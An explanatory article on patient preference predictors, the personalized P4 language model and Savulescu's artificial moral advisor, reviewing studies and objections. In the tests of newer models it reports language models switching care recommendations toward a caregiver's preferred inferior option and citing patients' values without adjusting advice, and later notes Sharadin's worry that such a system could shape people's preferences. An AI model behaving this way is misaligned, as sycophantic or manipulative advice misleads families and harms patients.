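# Personalized patient preference predictors and AI that advises by a person's own values

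## Rid and Wendler's predictor based on population data

A patient preference predictor (PPP) is a proposed tool for medical decisions about people who can no longer make their own. It would use facts about the patient and the stated choices of similar people to estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full design in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014). *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on one patient's own records and writing. One co-author, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, had earlier suggested software that advises its users by their own moral principles.

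A preference predictor is meant for patients who can't decide for themselves, and such patients are common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key decision came up. Among psychiatric inpatients, the average was nearer 40–45%. People can record their treatment wishes in an advance directive, or use one to name someone to decide for them. Most never write one, and the directives that exist are often too vague to guide the specific decision. The decision then passes to a surrogate, usually a relative.

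Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided, not by what the surrogate would want. For example, a daughter whose comatose father may need dialysis has to ask whether he would have wanted it in a coma. The standard shifts to the patient's best interests only when nobody knows anything about the patient's wishes or values.

### How well relatives guess

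Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate guessed correctly, so they test surrogates' accuracy with patients who can still answer. They ask a patient which treatments the patient would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes by machine and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 surrogate–patient pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time.

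The usual remedies did not help. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better than those who had not. Part of the trouble may be projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. (Couples do often agree, so this is not a mistake in every case.)

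Other papers describe surrogates as much less accurate. Earp and colleagues put their accuracy at "only slightly greater than chance", citing the same 2006 review among other works. That phrase covers only cases in which it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated, while the 68% is an average over all the scenarios, including some where most people would answer alike. Accuracy clearly depends on difficulty. Surrogates in these studies reached 78% on a subset of scenarios about familiar conditions and treatments, so they must have scored below 68% on the rest. The unclear cases are also the ones where doctors most need to know what the patient would have wanted. Still, Earp and colleagues go on to say, without the qualification, that surrogate accuracy "seems to hover around chance". This claims more than the pooled figure supports, since 68% is well above the 50% expected from guessing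 on a yes-or-no question.

Surrogates may do worse in real decisions than in hypothetical ones, since at the bedside they are frightened or grieving and have medical facts to absorb. Rid and Wendler cite their own 2011 systematic review, which found that at least a third of surrogates suffer emotional burden from helping to decide. Much of that burden comes from doubt about whether they chose rightly. Surrogates who felt sure of the patient's wishes coped better, and some described themselves as carrying out a decision the patient had already made. A predictor is meant to ease this burden as well as improve accuracy.

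### What most people would choose

The case for a statistical tool began with a study of 401 people, which Smucker and colleagues published in 2000 and Houts and colleagues followed up in 2002. Researchers compared surrogates' predictions with a crude rule that used no knowledge of the individual and assumed every patient would choose what most people in the group had chosen. Rid and Wendler report that the rule predicted patients' choices as accurately as the surrogates did.

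Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried something similar with public opinion data. Surveys had found that most Americans regard a life without the ability to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one national survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people do want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of an outcome they find acceptable. The team combined these findings into a rule, which predicts that a patient would want treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it if the chance of permanently losing those abilities is above 99%.

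They then applied the rule to scenarios from the existing surrogate studies. It matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios.

The test was rough. Many scenarios gave no probabilities, only phrases such as "unlikely", so the team treated gloomy wording as a prediction of refusal and hopeful wording as a prediction of acceptance. They also left out scenarios about health states for which they had no public opinion data, so the rule was tested only where the public's view was already known. Two methods with the same average accuracy can also make different mistakes. A majority rule is, by construction, wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, while a relative who knows that one of these patients would want treatment even in a coma can predict that correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues accept this point about the rule and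 propose collecting more data to find out which characteristics go with the minority view, then building those characteristics in.

### From a majority rule to a predictor

Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor (PPP) starts with a survey of a representative sample of adults in a region. Most of its roughly 110 to 130 questions are about the respondent, including their age, education, income, religion, attitudes to death and exposure to intensive care. Six questions cover general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality suffers. The rest ask which treatments the respondent would choose in 10 to 20 scenarios and how strongly they hold those preferences.

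The scenarios took the most thought. Some older questionnaires asked people whether they would want, say, gallbladder surgery if they had Alzheimer's disease, without explaining how the surgery was likely to turn out. Rid and Wendler think such answers reveal little, because people want treatments for what they lead to. They start instead from an existing instrument that describes treatments by burden and outcome, and extend it. Each of their scenarios specifies:

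1. how impaired the patient's thinking is before treatment;
2. how burdensome and risky the treatment is;
3. the condition the patient may end up in;
4. how likely that condition is;
5. how long it would last.

A scenario can have several possible outcomes. A respondent might imagine being unconscious and facing high-burden treatment, with a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of six to twelve months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. The alternative to treatment is always palliative care and death. These categories allow millions of combinations, so the designers would have to pick the few that are common in practice or difficult, and that change people's answers.

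Next, statisticians would model how the personal characteristics correlate with the choices. Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education, unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. A clinician would enter her characteristics and circumstances, and the model would return the probability that she would have wanted treatment.

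The PPP is used only if both the patient's wishes and the treatment that would serve her best are unclear. The proposal leaves open how much weight the prediction should then carry. A companion paper, *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions* (2014), offers three possible roles, which Funer and Hempeler summarize. The prediction could be one more consideration for the surrogate and the doctors to discuss, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that holds unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. The 2007 paper had raised the possibility of replacing surrogates altogether.

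Rid and Wendler acknowledge some serious practical problems. People who leave no directive because they refuse to think about incapacity may also refuse the survey. Surrogates would supply much of the information about the patient, so a son who projects his own religiousness onto his mother when predicting her choice may do the same when describing her characteristics. Hospital managers might manipulate the predictor to free up beds, so Rid and Wendler want an independent nonprofit to run it and a public version that anyone can try. The predictor may also fail to relieve families. A relative who felt sure of the patient's wishes may lose that confidence on learning that the model estimates a 30% chance that the relative is wrong.

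The biggest gap was in the evidence for the central hypothesis. Rid and Wendler argued that if the average person's preference already predicts as well as a surrogate, a prediction adjusted for individual characteristics should do better. But when Smucker's team added age, education and other variables to their model, using the one data set that could test this, its predictions did not improve. Rid and Wendler mention this in an endnote and attribute it to a uniform sample, in which everyone was over 65, about 90% were white, and about 70% were married. That explanation is reasonable, but in 2014 it had not been confirmed. Studies had shown that treatment choices differ on average by characteristics such as age, gender and race, but not that these characteristics can predict an individual's choice.

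### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Most of the philosophical criticism would stand even if the predictor worked. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) discusses the case of Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He cannot speak and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether the team should conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy.

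Sharadin argued in 2018 that inferences like this one run into what legal scholars know as the problem of naked statistical evidence. In a stock example, a stadium holds 1,000 people, but the records show that only 400 paid. Any spectator chosen at random probably sneaked in, yet few of us think a court should hold that spectator liable on the numbers alone. The evidence is about the crowd, not this person in particular. Similarly, a fact about Black patients in general seems to be the wrong kind of basis for a verdict about Mr T.

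The comparison has some merit, but hospitals differ from courts in two relevant ways. A court that lacks proper evidence can dismiss the claim, but Mr T's doctors have no neutral option, since withholding the tube is as much a decision as inserting it. A court's verdict also imposes something on the defendant, whereas the doctors are trying to serve their patient. If group data are the only evidence left about what he would want, ignoring them does not obviously show him more respect.

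In the strong form of Stephen John's objection to the PPP, as Earp and colleagues summarize it, decisions for a formerly autonomous person should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that the person used or would have used. The 57-year-old woman might refuse treatment because she dreads dependence. The PPP's prediction is based partly on her college education, which would hardly be her reason for refusing. Even if the prediction is correct, she would not recognize the reasoning behind it as her own.

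This objection would also count against many human surrogates. A husband who thinks "hardly anyone would want to live like that, so she wouldn't either" is reasoning from the population too, and nobody thinks this disqualifies him as a surrogate. In 2022 Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the predictor against the autonomy critics in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. An introduction to the same issue, *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence* (2022), described their article as raising questions about the means by which we come to decide for others, which is a fair description of the dispute. If substituted judgment only requires the decision the patient would have made, then better evidence of that decision is an improvement, whatever its source. John's position requires a more demanding reading of the standard, in which the surrogate must reconstruct the patient's reasoning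 as well as the decision.

In his 2019 article, Sharadin grants that using a PPP is sometimes justified and asks how to build one. Some inputs seem improper even if they predict well. If victims of domestic abuse more often refused palliative care because they believed they deserved to suffer, for example, Sharadin would keep that belief out of the model. He would also exclude a preference for basketball over American football, however well it correlated with treatment choices, because it is peripheral to who most people are. The remaining inputs need weights, and he doubts that any data could settle how much a patient's ethnicity should count relative to their religion. Reasonable people will therefore build different models, which will sometimes give different predictions for the same patient. He tentatively proposes giving the competing predictions equal weight.

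The worry about weights is the less troubling of the two. If the aim is accuracy, fitting a statistical model to survey data is a standard way to find the weights, and researchers can compare models by testing them on patients whose answers they already know. Deciding what to exclude is harder because it is in tension with substituted judgment. A competent patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason, and doctors will generally comply, but a predictor that screens out bad reasons predicts the choice of a somewhat idealized patient.

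Jakob Mainz's objection concerns second-order preferences, meaning preferences about how others decide one's treatment or work out one's wishes. Some people may prefer their daughter's mistaken guess to a computer's correct one. For them, an accurate PPP would deliver the right treatment and still override something they cared about. The objection seems right, but it counts against using the tool on people who don't want it, and Rid and Wendler already wanted ways to opt out. The 2007 paper had suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or on the prediction. Many people would apparently accept statistical help. In a survey cited in the discussion of Mr T, 78.9% of patients wanted aggregate data to play a part in decisions about them. Neither the survey nor the opt-out solves the problem of patients who left no instructions, because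 their views on predictors are as unknown as their views on treatment.

### The Swiss test of 2025

The PPP remained a design for over a decade. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, then built what they describe as the first proof of concept to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped.

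They trained three models. One used only demographic data, a clinical model used information that a hospital is likely to have in its electronic records, and a personalized model added richer information about the individual. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study, lists some of this richer information: how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely or outgoing they were. The best accuracy was 70.6%, measured by repeatedly training a model on four fifths of the people and testing it on the remaining fifth. All three models predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

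As the hosts recall, about 800 partners scored around 58%, the demographic model above 60% and the personalized model above 70%. These figures come from a conversation and are approximate. The hosts also mention that a fair number of partners answered "I don't know". If the 58% counts those answers as errors, it combines them with wrong guesses, which a doctor at the bedside would treat quite differently.

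Smucker's old result suggests a harder baseline than the partners' guesses, a rule that always picks the majority answer. If 55% of the participants wanted resuscitation, this rule scores 55% and the best model beats it by more than 15 points. If 70% did, the model's lead shrinks to about half a point. The real figure probably lies in between. A model trained on demographics can always fall back on the majority answer, so it should seldom do worse than the rule. By the hosts' account, the personalized model did better than the demographic one, so it should also beat the rule, though possibly by only a little. The hosts add that age, sex and other basic facts were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and stated values.

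Starke and colleagues also compare their result with typical estimates of surrogate accuracy in the literature and judge it equal or better. This comparison is less direct than the one with the partners, because the 68% from 2006 is an average over 151 scenarios, while the Swiss models were tested on a single question.

*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, an analysis of a national survey of older Swiss adults, reports that people who overestimate the chance of surviving resuscitation are more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers learns to reproduce choices that some respondents might change if they knew the odds. Rid and Wendler foresaw this problem and wanted their survey to inform people before asking for their preferences, which a general survey of ageing is not meant to do.

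*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors remain unused in practice because their design ignores the setting, timing and relationships involved in real decisions. Its example is neuro-intensive care, where doctors may have to decide quickly about a patient with a severe brain injury.

Starke and colleagues call their system a PPP. Earp and his co-authors, who call the personalized predictor a P4, have described Starke's system as "P4-like", although Starke had criticized the P4 in a 2024 paper with Jox, *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. Each label is partly right. The most detailed of the Swiss models resembles a P4 because it uses what a person says they value, which goes well beyond age and sex. But like a PPP, it learned from other people's answers what those values imply for resuscitation, and it uses nothing the patient wrote.

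## The personalized predictor proposed in 2024

Earp and colleagues wanted their 2024 predictor to use what the patient had said, whereas the PPP relies on other people's answers. They introduced the idea with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. She survives, but lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness, and receives food and water through a tube. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue the feeding or to stop it and let her die. S never wrote an advance directive, and her husband disagrees with her parents about what she would have wanted.

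A PPP might predict that most young women with S's background would refuse the feeding. The husband and the parents could both accept this and still disagree, because their dispute is about S herself. The personalized predictor (P4) would be a language model further trained on text by or about S, a kind of "digital psychological twin" that the family could question about her wishes. In the paper's illustration, P4 estimates a high chance that S would want the feeding to continue, even though most similar women would not.

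### What the model would learn from

Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which developers could combine:

1. A model trained on the person's own writing, such as emails, blogs and social media posts, perhaps with past treatment decisions from health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors.
2. A model trained on answers the person gave, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments. This is the PPP's survey put to one individual.
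3. A model trained on choices in experiments that make people trade one consideration against another, possibly in the form of a phone game. The aim is to bring out values that people can't easily report.
4. A model that also uses what relatives and friends believe the patient would want, mostly collected after the patient loses capacity.
5. A model that uses any of these data but starts from a base model trained on population surveys or health records, in place of a general-purpose one.

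The versions differ a lot in how much the model has to infer. If S had answered questions about feeding tubes, it would only need to extend her answers to a slightly different case. With only her emails, it would have to infer her view of tube feeding from messages about other things. Few 26-year-olds have filled in such a questionnaire, so the likely sources for S are her ordinary writing and the relatives who disagree about her.

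All five versions rely on fine-tuning. A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller collection, in this case the patient's. As Earp and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning adjusts the last few layers of the network, so the model keeps its general language ability while its output takes on features of the new text.

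Developers can also give some data more weight. An epoch is one full pass through a data set, and training for more epochs generally gives that data more influence on the model. A P4 might train for several epochs on S's medical questionnaires but only one on her shopping history. Earp and colleagues leave the right balance to be determined by testing. They would also let patients exclude some data entirely, such as old social media posts that no longer reflect their views.

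The P4's most obvious output is a prediction of whether S would want the feeding. It would also estimate her second-order preferences, such as how much say she would want her husband and parents to have. And it would estimate how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel, which matters when her preferences conflict. If S mildly preferred to stop the feeding but cared a great deal about her parents accepting the decision, the doctors would have a reason to wait.

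S might have had firm views that her emails barely record, so the model's certainty could differ from hers. Language models tend to write in an assured tone even when they have little evidence, and Earp and colleagues acknowledge that families could rely on a P4 too much as a result. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to calculate and report its own confidence, and want developers to address this problem before any clinical use.

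### The claimed advantages over the PPP

Earp and colleagues expect the P4 to be more accurate than a PPP, since a PPP can be right about an individual only if that individual is close enough to the group average. They also expect it to cover more situations. A PPP is most reliable on the scenarios in its survey, whereas a model of a patient's general outlook might extend to decisions no survey asked about. Their third claim, and the one they care about most, is that the P4 is less open to the objection that population data are the wrong basis for a decision about one person.

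They go further on accuracy and claim that, given enough personal data, S need not resemble anyone else, which is too strong. Suppose her emails show that she hated depending on people and that she was religious. That doesn't settle whether she would want tube feeding, so the model has to infer the answer using its original training text, which other people wrote. The P4 therefore still uses population patterns, although it applies them to S's own words and not just to her age and education. The prediction would rest mainly on S only if she had written about something close to her present situation.

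The reply to the autonomy objection has a similar weakness. A milder version of the objection requires only that a decision for S rest on information she would not reject as irrelevant to her preferences. Some personal data clearly meet this standard. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical P4 that supports its prediction by pointing to an old email. In the email, the patient wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke, and said he himself would never want to live like that. A relative could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it. But the 2024 proposal also allows purchase and browsing histories. If S's shopping happened to predict her choice, the data would be personal but have nothing to do with her reasons.

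### When the patient never agreed

Ideally, people would decide in advance whether they want a P4, what data it may use and how to weigh its prediction against their relatives' views. For patients who never did, Earp and colleagues list four options for doctors: ask the surrogate for consent, use only public information that data protection law does not restrict, go ahead without consent, or not use a P4. They take no position, except that early uses should follow existing law and ethical standards.

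Surrogate consent is awkward in S's case because her husband and her parents are the people in dispute, and each might agree to the model or refuse it depending on which answer they expected. Using public information avoids this problem, but a 26-year-old who isn't a public figure may have left little of it. More generally, Earp and colleagues say that predictors help most when no surrogate is available, and those patients have no relative who can consent.

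### Whether a language model could do it

In 2024, Earp and colleagues had only their own informal experiments as evidence about medical wishes, so they argued from related results. Fine-tuned models had imitated the style and arguments of three of the co-authors and of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and other models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers. Earp and colleagues admitted that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to life-or-death decisions, but they reasoned that because a language model's main function is prediction, it should be able to predict medical preferences too if it has good enough data.

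The article drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin argued that skill at predicting text doesn't guarantee skill at predicting choices. He pointed out that models of the atmosphere are also built for prediction, yet nobody expects them to predict what patients want, however much data they receive. He is right about the conclusion, but the comparison is a little unfair, because language models, unlike atmospheric models, train on text in which many people discuss illness, dying and what they could bear.

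His other technical objection is that politeness, punctuation and other details that should make no difference in a prompt (the instructions and questions a user gives a model) can change the answer. Fine-tuning can also change which wordings work. If S's husband asked whether she would want to be kept alive by a tube, and her mother asked whether she would want her family to let her starve, the same model could give them opposite answers. Sharadin doubts that anyone could validate a prompt across all the cases a P4 would be used for. Starke and Jox write that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who was for or against life support depending on how the question was phrased.

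Starke and Jox also worry that even a fine-tuned model could fall back on the view most common in its original training text. If S belonged to the minority who would want feeding, this would make the model predict her wishes incorrectly. It might also express the prediction in her own wording, which would make the mistake more convincing to her family.

Rzepiński and colleagues wanted more than accuracy from a P4. They compared it with gene therapies, which draw on causal knowledge of molecular mechanisms. A P4 relies on analogy instead, so in their view it can never establish with certainty that a decision matches the patient's wishes.

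That last objection is the easiest to answer. Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that no surrogate offers certainty either, and that doctors often use treatments they know to work without fully knowing why. They concede more about prompts, suggesting combining the answers to several wordings and restricting users to prompts that developers have tested, and add that framing sways people too.

Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the patient's data shape the model, through the number of layers and epochs. Falling back on the majority view may therefore be fixable, but it would be hard to tell whether anyone had fixed it for a particular patient, since a model that has fallen back looks just like a good model of someone who agrees with the majority. Earp and colleagues twice quote another commentator, Meier, who says "let's build them and find out", and they accept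 that they can't settle these questions by argument.

### Tests of newer models

The critics were writing about the models of early 2024. Later tests have mostly examined whether a model changes its advice appropriately once it has a statement of the patient's values, which is a narrower ability than the P4 needs.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 two case descriptions, one from oncology and one from cardiology. Each came with a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or with no stated preference. The models rated their own recommendations for aggressiveness from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time, yet their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu's text also gives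 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the study's own index.)

It is hard to say whether these shifts were too small, because nobody established how much a good doctor's advice would have shifted. The average also includes statements that gave no reason for more or less aggressive treatment, such as a wish to hear all the options. The pilot ran each combination only once.

On the eight statements that should have pushed the advice in a particular direction, DeepSeek-R1's advice shifted as expected every time and Gemini 3 Pro's only five times. So a model can mention a patient's values without adjusting its advice to fit them, which is a reason for caution about any explanation a P4 gives for its prediction.

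The models also differed before anyone stated a preference. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0. If their predictions differ in the same way, the answer may depend on which model the developers happened to fine-tune when S has written little. Sharadin thinks the P4 makes the problem of competing models worse than it was for the PPP.

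Models are also still sensitive to the person asking. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested conversations in which some caregivers said they preferred an inferior option. By the fifth turn, models had switched their recommendation 44.7% of the time in those conversations, compared with 15.2% when the caregiver stayed neutral. The rates were nearly the same when the speaker was the patient. These models were advising on care, not predicting anyone's wishes, so the figures don't apply directly to a P4. But S's husband and parents would each come to a P4 with their own preference, and its prediction might shift toward the preference of whoever was typing. Asking the model a fixed set of questions before the relatives start talking to it would probably help.

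Earp and colleagues cite a 2024 proof of concept by Nolan and colleagues, in which language models produced medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values. The models were again given the patients' values, whereas a P4 would have to infer them. Medical reasonableness is also a weak test for a case like S's, because her doctors regard both continuing and stopping as open options. A model could pass the test without helping to choose between them.

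### What the 85% figure means

The best evidence that a model can infer an individual's views comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and opinions on social issues. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

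Earp and colleagues write that the model predicted people's views with about 85% accuracy, and that a P4 with roughly that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But as they correctly explain elsewhere in the article, the 85% is the model's agreement with the participants divided by the participants' agreement with themselves two weeks later. This ratio can't be compared with the surrogates' 68%, which is a raw score.

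The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes. The last column below shows each figure divided by 79.5%, the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
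| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The division raises every method's score. Giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, still scores 75% after the division. If people were about as consistent in the 2024 version, its 85% would mean the model matched roughly 68% of answers.

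Surrogates also scored 68% in the 2006 review, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Random guessing gets 35% on these survey questions and 50% on a yes-or-no question about treatment, so 68% is harder to reach on the survey. A fair comparison would also adjust the surrogates' score for how consistent patients are. If patients repeated 80% of their answers, the surrogates' adjusted score would also be 85%.

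The study offers the P4 some support. With the interviews, the model scored ten points higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, so it was not just repeating the majority view. But it still leaned toward that view. Simulations based on demographic facts gave answers that varied less from person to person than real people's answers do, and adding the interviews and survey answers closed only 57% of the gap.

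Other results are less encouraging. The short self-descriptions were almost useless, which suggests that a model needs a lot of relevant text. The interview transcripts averaged about 6,500 words and covered a planned range of topics, which S's emails would not. In economic games with real money, the interviews and survey answers did not improve predictions over demographic facts. Games are a poor substitute for decisions about tube feeding, but they were the part of the study in which choices had consequences.

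Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model and reached 75.2%, but they trained it on other participants' interviews and answers. They didn't try training a model on one person's material, as a P4 would. Decision trees, an older statistical method that uses no language model, reached 72.6% by learning from other people's answers to the same questions. A detailed PPP might therefore do about as well as a P4 where good survey data exist, and the language model's advantage would be on questions that no survey has covered.

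### Why nobody can check the real case

None of these tests involved patients who had lost capacity, and no test could settle whether a P4 was right about one of them. S will die if her family stops the feeding, and if they continue it, she will probably never be able to tell them whether they chose correctly. A patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before it. Starke and Jox contrast this with diagnostic software, where doctors can find out later whether the answer was right.

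The main substitute is to test predictions on people who can still answer, as the surrogate studies did. Earp and colleagues would also include people who are close to losing capacity. A model would use only earlier data, and researchers would compare its predictions with what these people say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovery. Such studies could show that a P4 predicts preferences more accurately than surrogates on average, but not that people in a real crisis choose as they do on a questionnaire.

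Some of the errors will also come from patients, who don't always answer the same question the same way. One commentator, Kim, has suggested that surrogates may already be about as accurate as anyone can be. Patients' inconsistency makes this possible, but a predictor can be right more often than patients agree with themselves. Someone who gives their usual answer nine times out of ten will give matching answers to a repeated question only 82% of the time, while a predictor that always picked the usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

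Predictions become harder to check once a hospital acts on them. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) points out that falsely predicting a patient would refuse resuscitation can be fatal, while falsely predicting acceptance leaves time for doctors and relatives to reconsider. A hospital that compared predictions with survivors' later answers would miss the fatal errors. Ahmad suggests penalizing false predictions of refusal more heavily in training. That seems sensible, but it biases the model away from the patient's most likely choice, and someone has to decide by how much.

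Ballantyne and Style, two of the 2024 commentators, suggest avoiding part of the problem by having a P4 draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. S could have crossed out whatever was wrong, and her corrections would have shown how accurate the model was. But Sharadin warns that a system trained only for accuracy can also improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict, as video recommendations may do with viewers' tastes. That could happen here, since people who have never thought about tube feeding might just accept whatever the draft says.

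Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype, and had not formally tested it, when a journal accepted their reply in February 2026. No published test of a full P4 seems to have appeared since. The Swiss resuscitation study comes closest, but it used no language model. Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that no hospital had put an AI surrogate into clinical use. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's proposers, is developing a related method in which patients make choices in sample scenarios. He has declared that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., so there is good reason for independent groups to run the tests.

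## The link to Savulescu's artificial moral advisor

Nine years before the P4, Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would help people live up to their own values. The 2024 P4 paper ends by placing treatment decisions within this wider project. Earp and colleagues write that such software could infer a person's values from "their explicit input, behavior and statements" and find the options that best serve those values. They call the P4's subject prudential because it concerns what a patient would prefer for herself. The wider project also covers moral decisions, and they say they have only begun to explore it.

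*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes how the 2015 version would have worked. Users would rank their values, and the software would recommend actions that fit the ranking. It would also monitor their bodies, states of mind and surroundings, and warn them about anything likely to impair their moral judgment.

### How the advisor would work

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed this into the artificial moral advisor (AMA). They start from the fact that people often fail to meet their own standards. For example, a shopper who cares about animal welfare may choose eggs by the picture on the box because finding out how the farm treats its hens takes too long.

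AMA users would tell the software which principles matter to them. Most people have no moral theory to enter, so they could instead answer questions about what they would think right in various situations, and the AMA would work out rules from the answers and store them for later. There could also be ready-made versions, so that a Catholic who wants to follow the Church's teaching but isn't sure how it applies could pick one prepared by Catholic experts.

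The AMA would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit the user's standards. For someone choosing a restaurant, it might check which ones avoid meat from intensive farms. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would get advice based on expected utility alone. For other users, the AMA would weigh expected utility alongside other considerations, such as religious rules.

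The artificial moral advisor (AMA) is modeled on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Roughly, Firth's theory holds that calling an act wrong means that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. He gave the observer six features, and the AMA fully shares three of them.

| Firth's ideal observer | The AMA |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers only facts that matter by the user's standards |
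| Can picture and use all those facts at once | Processes more than a person could, but only the relevant facts |
| Is disinterested, favoring nobody in particular | Same, unless the user tells it to favor someone |
| Is dispassionate | Same, though it may advise on which emotions suit a situation |
| Is consistent | Same: equal principles and facts give equal advice |
| Is otherwise a normal person | Is not a person; the human user supplies the rest |

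Firth's observer was also absolute, meaning that its verdicts did not depend on anyone's particular outlook. The AMA's advice is agent-relative because it judges by the standards of the person it advises. "You ought to go to that restaurant" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". Two users could therefore receive opposite advice about the same facts, and both pieces of advice could be good.

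Giubilini and Savulescu call the artificial moral advisor (AMA) "quasi-relativistic". They don't think relativism is defensible, but they start from users' own principles to respect users' autonomy, and they hope the AMA would gradually lead people toward better principles. They also limit what users can enter, using "moral filters" built with the help of a panel of moral experts, so that the AMA would not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal. They justify this on practical grounds, since liberal societies already enforce some basic rules on people who reject them. They accept that killing or stealing is occasionally right, and that the AMA would be no help in those cases.

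Such a filter would be awkward in a hospital. Some people think withdrawing a feeding tube is killing and others think it is letting someone die, so the designers would have to take a side on a question that might divide S's family. The AMA would also be hard to keep consistent if it were a language model, because the wording of a question can greatly change the answer.

### From stated principles to inferred values

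In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) criticize the artificial moral advisor that two of them had proposed. The advisor relies on users to state their values and treats those values as fixed until the users change them. But people often learn what they value by looking back at their choices, and their values shift with experience.

Giubilini and colleagues' alternative, iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), would infer the user's values. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material that the user selects, such as personal reflections, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas, perhaps with records of behavior. This is the P4's technique, and they cite the P4 as a related use. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested personalized models for moral guidance.

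They imagine a user, Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and a lot of travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that she is visiting home less often and now seems to be putting her career ahead of her family. It would explain what it based this on and how confident it was. Alex could accept or reject the description, and they think even rejecting it would help her understand herself.

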